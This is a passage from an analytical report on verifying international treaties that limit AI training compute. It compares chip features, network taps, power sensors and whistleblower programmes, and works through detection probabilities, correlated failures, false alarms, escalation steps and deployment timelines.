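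| Whom one must trust | The chip's designer and manufacturer | The makers of the tap and whoever runs the replay | The sensor's maker and the inspectors who supervise reference recordings | The inspectors and cameras that confirm the limits are still in place |
| What it exposes | Little, if the chip's security holds | Traffic, though the verifier may see only hashes | When the chips are busy and how hard they work | The amount and speed of traffic |
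| Fits existing chips? | Partly, because only recent chips have the basic features | Yes, except for links inside a server | Yes | Yes, except for licence locks built into the chip |
| Readiness in late 2026 | Basic features on sale, treaty-grade versions years away | Designs, simulations and early pilots | Tests on single chips and in simulation | Prototype for one server tray |

The second row shows the largest gap. Apart from licence locks, which need tamper-proof hardware that nobody has yet built, none of these checks can detect a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about. To find one, the verifier depends on its inventory of chips and on people who are willing to talk.

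### The weakest question

A regime is only about as strong as its least covered question, because a developer would cheat there. The table below applies this rule to a hypothetical regime. The percentages are invented, and each is the chance that a check would detect a large violation. The last column assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently.

| Violation | First check | Second check | People | At least one succeeds |
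|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report of a training run | Replay, 80% | Network taps, 60% | 30% | 94% |
| Honest report of a forbidden run | Comparison with the limit, 90% | Capability tests, 40% | 30% | 96% |
| Undeclared work on declared chips | Network taps, 70% | Power sensors, 40% | 30% | 87% |
| Undeclared chips | Chip tracing, 40% | Satellite images, 10% | 30% | 62% |

The last column is 1 minus the product of the chances that each check fails. For undeclared chips, that is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about 62 per cent. A developer who knew these figures would build a secret cluster, so perfecting replay and network taps would leave the regime's overall strength at 62 per cent. Raising the chance that people reveal a violation from 30 to 50 per cent would increase the overall strength to 73 per cent.

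The rule assumes that every kind of cheating takes the same time and money. A secret data centre takes years and a great deal of money to build, so a developer in a hurry might accept the higher risk of using its declared chips. Baker and colleagues mention this exception and also note that small violations can add up. If the verifier can miss 60 per cent of a forbidden run's computing on declared chips and another 60 per cent on undeclared ones, a developer could complete the run by splitting it between the two.

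The suggested stricter thresholds could each be half the overall limit. Then two violations that are each too small to detect cannot add up to more than the limit, but the verifier's instruments must be twice as sensitive. Splitting a violation can also raise the developer's risk of being caught, because the developer then has to escape detection in two places.

### When checks fail together

Independent checks are powerful in combination. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives an example in which a prover has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another. If the two are fully independent, its chance of getting past both is

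0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

Now suppose, as a variation on that example, that there is a 4 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that defeats both mechanisms. Each is still exactly as good by itself, with overall failure rates of 20 and 5 per cent. But the chance of getting past both rises to

0.04 + (0.16 × 0.01 ÷ 0.96) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 per cent

The shared flaw makes successful cheating about four times as likely. Adding a third mechanism with the same flaw could not reduce that likelihood below 4 per cent, however well the mechanism worked otherwise.

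The checks in every published scheme could plausibly share flaws. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers: on-chip features, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Yet data from the taps and the sensors might go to the same trusted cluster for analysis, so a fault in that cluster could disable both layers. The three layers that rely on people would all be weaker if only a few loyal staff knew about a violation. The six layers may therefore provide much less protection than they would if they were fully independent.

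Using different suppliers and sources of trust reduces this problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests running confidential computing and network taps in parallel, because confidential computing depends on keys inside the AI chips and network taps depend on separate networking hardware. It also warns that complex combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways, and that several mechanisms together may reveal more secrets than any one of them would.

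Repeating a check has the same limitation as adding another. If each attempt were independent, a monthly check with a 20 per cent chance of catching a continuing violation would catch it within a year 93 per cent of the time. But if the check misses the violation because of a permanent blind spot, it will miss it every month. The power monitor that Kimpson and colleagues simulated had such a blind spot for some disguised training runs.

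Weak checks can still help by making cheating more complicated. Baker and colleagues list 15 supplementary ones, including financial audits, documents from data-centre suppliers and inspections during construction to look for hidden rooms. They also suggest checking whether a company's account of itself is plausible. For example, an AI developer that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would deserve a closer look. A determined government could get around any of these checks, but it would usually have to involve more people, any of whom might report it.

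### Evidence from people

Large AI projects employ a lot of people. OpenAI credits 287 contributors in its paper on GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which provided the computers. Meta credits 529 people for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credits 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the data centres' builders and maintenance staff.

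Baker and colleagues propose a formal programme that lets these people speak safely. The developer would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier has secured, and everyone would stay equally long so that nobody stood out. On a supervised computer, employees would read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. The verifier could offer money or asylum, and give these rewards only after confirming an allegation, to discourage false ones. Financial regulators already depend on similar programmes. In the United States, whistleblowers received about $600 million in 2023 for information that contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines.

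Interviews can also reveal violations that employees want to conceal, because a group of people may struggle to tell the same false story. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse the technology. National intelligence agencies can work without the prover's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. However, other countries may find it hard to judge evidence when an agency won't disclose its source.

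Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, but *Verification for International AI Governance* is much more doubtful when national security is at stake. A government can choose loyal staff, hide the work from everyone else and threaten families, and no inspector could prove that it had not done so. The paper therefore assumes that whistleblowers can help in open settings such as academic research, but not in armies or secret state projects. That is the better assumption for a treaty between rivals, though it may be too pessimistic about projects that need thousands of outside contractors.

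Human evidence is valuable even when it is unreliable, because the loyalty, fear or ignorance that keeps people from reporting is different from the technical flaws that make devices fail. Defeating a technical check also creates potential witnesses, since someone has to tamper with a chip or falsify a log. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design would normally go through several layers of approval and become known to many people in the company.

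The number of potential witnesses may fall as AI systems do more of the engineering. If everyone who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 94 per cent with 287 people, 18 per cent with 20 and 5 per cent with five. These figures are probably too high, because a government that needed only five people would pick the five it trusted most.

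Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including leaders, data-centre staff and those who oversee the AI systems. A violation on declared chips might eventually need very few people, but a secret cluster would still need builders, electricians and suppliers. Evidence from people should therefore remain useful longest for detecting secret clusters, where the technical checks are weakest.

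Developers could also be required to train the AI systems that do their engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but they would then be another person who knew about the violation. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that building AI systems that refuse to break international agreements is probably feasible for the systems of that time after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

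### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms will have innocent explanations, even if the equipment is good. Imagine a monitor that detects 95 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of innocent sites each month. If it covers 1,000 sites and one of them is cheating, it will raise about ten false alarms and probably one true one. The general rule is:

odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm at a guilty site ÷ chance of an alarm at an innocent site)

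Here the odds that the site is guilty are 1 to 999 before the alarm, and the alarm multiplies them by 95, so the site has about a 9 per cent chance of being guilty. If a second, independent monitor with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But if an unusual, lawful job can trigger both monitors, the second alarm raises the chance by much less.

The result also depends on how likely the verifier thought cheating was beforehand. A government that put the chance at 10 per cent would raise it to 91 per cent after the first alarm. Two governments could therefore agree on every detail of the equipment and draw opposite conclusions from the same reading.

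A clean record raises the same difficulty. In the hypothetical regime with a 62 per cent chance of catching a secret cluster, a verifier that initially put the probability of such a cluster at 10 per cent would lower it to about 4 per cent after finding nothing. If the chance of detection were 20 per cent, the probability would fall only to 8 per cent.

How much remaining suspicion to accept is a political choice, as it was when American and Soviet negotiators argued over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. *Verification for International AI Governance* asks how much a verifier should worry if it has perfect certainty about 80 per cent of a country's hardware and none about the rest, and concludes that there is no short answer. The remaining 20 per cent might be tolerable in a country with few chips if the limit is near the frontier, but it would be far too much for the 10²⁴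 FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

### From a query to a halt

A verifier that could only accept or denounce a country's records would have to ignore most ambiguous evidence or risk the treaty over a faulty sensor. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps in between:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle many misunderstandings quietly, as similar bodies have done in arms control.
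2. **Investigate one site or organisation closely.** Inspectors might check more chips, replay more of the work or interview more staff. Because this is expensive and disruptive, it also gives the developer a reason to keep good records.
3. **Use more intrusive methods.** Tests could reveal more than a pass or fail. People could start to examine the declarations directly, beginning with the developer's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier reading the code.
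4. **Demand a temporary halt.** The developer would switch off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continued.
5. **Apply part of a penalty.** This would discourage a country from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish in full.

Each step is more burdensome than the last, so it makes sense to take them in order if there is time. At the site that could pass the limit in seven hours, a forbidden run could finish before the commission met, so the verifier would have to demand the halt first and investigate afterwards. Halting declared clusters also would not stop a run on a secret one.

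The verifier may also have to establish who was responsible for a violation. A cloud company may not know what its customer did, and a government may not know what a company on its territory did. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. If either fails to report one, that is evidence that it was involved.

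### How long each mechanism would take

Published estimates range from no time at all to most of a decade.

| Mechanism | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Available immediately | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| Off-chip devices | Perhaps only several months | *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025 |
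| Removing fast cables and limiting bandwidth | One year of preparation | Clymer |
| A FlexHEG security device fitted to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training | About three years to a deployable proof of concept | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026 |
| New security features inside chips | 18 months to four years, plus four years to spread | Estimate cited by Ansari, 2026 |

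The estimates are expert guesses that assume serious effort, which has mostly been missing. Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, FlexHEG is still at an early stage.

The estimate of "several months" for off-chip devices should also be read with caution, because *Verification for International AI Governance* describes rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and likely to become verifiable with five years of serious work. A simple device might take months, but a complete regime would also need trusted places to analyse the data, agreed procedures and installation everywhere. Baker and colleagues think each chip might need its own device to achieve the smallest margins of error. With 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, that would be a major manufacturing project. Using one sensor per rack would reduce the number to about 280,000 if every rack held 72 chips, but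 the readings would be less precise.

### Which to build first

These timescales are a reason to start with people, inspections and off-chip devices, and move to better chips later. The margins of error are another reason, because imprecise devices are most useful early in an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing cannot produce a very dangerous model. As algorithms improve, the same amount could produce a more dangerous model, and the verifier will need the precision that Baker and colleagues expect from secure chips.

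There is also an argument for using on-chip mechanisms from the start. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that some leading chips already have confidential computing, so governments could quickly extend it to an important share of the world's computing power. Unlike taps or sensors, secure chips with licence locks could also help with undeclared clusters. The longer manufacturers sell chips without these features, the more chips governments will eventually have to replace or monitor in other ways.

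But a determined state could probably get past the current features, so a regime that relied on them alone would have a shared flaw that defeats every check at once. It makes more sense to start developing secure chips now but not rely on them until specialists have tried hard to break them. Baker and colleagues recommend this order for all the technical work, with pilot projects first, then attacks by the best available teams, such as intelligence agencies, and only then mass production.

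Governments could also introduce the rules gradually. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that a country could commit to the locations of its sensitive sites with a hash and reveal them after a delay that shrinks as trust grows. A few sites might be exempt at first. Neutral inspectors could visit before the rival state's inspectors do. These steps make an agreement easier to accept, but a false declaration could go unnoticed until the delay ends.

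### Who reads the evidence

Some critics think these checks address the easier half of the problem. An official still has to decide what each alarm means, and may have reasons to explain it away. A regulator may be too close to the company, or a president may not want to admit that a treaty has failed. The AI Futures Project takes this concern seriously in Plan A, where some of the imagined failures happen because the people in charge underestimate the risks they have approved, even though the monitoring works.

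One reply is that a treaty does not depend on a single official's honesty, because at least two governments receive the evidence and the one that feels threatened has every reason to take it seriously. Plan A also relies on incentives. It places data centres where the other side can reach them, so each side has less to gain from breaking the agreement, whatever the character of its officials. In the monitoring agreement that Daley uses as a test case, both countries would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are, which leaves less room to invent excuses later.

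The reply works well for clear violations but less well for ambiguous ones. Incentives can discourage a government from cheating, but they do not show whether an odd power reading is a fault or a training run. Both governments may prefer the innocent explanation if they want to keep the agreement, but a government that wants to leave may use a false alarm as its reason.

The critics are also right that good evidence cannot make countries want to cooperate. Daley's test case assumes that both countries would value warning of each other's progress. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) interprets the September meeting between the two presidents as a sign that neither country intends to slow down, although it did produce an "incident line" for AI emergencies. The countries could at least use such a line for their first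 queries about an ambiguous reading.

Writing the response into the treaty would remove some of the officials' discretion, but it could also shut down innocent developers. If two independent alarms automatically halted a site, about one halt in ten would affect an innocent developer, based on the figures used earlier, with one site in a thousand cheating.
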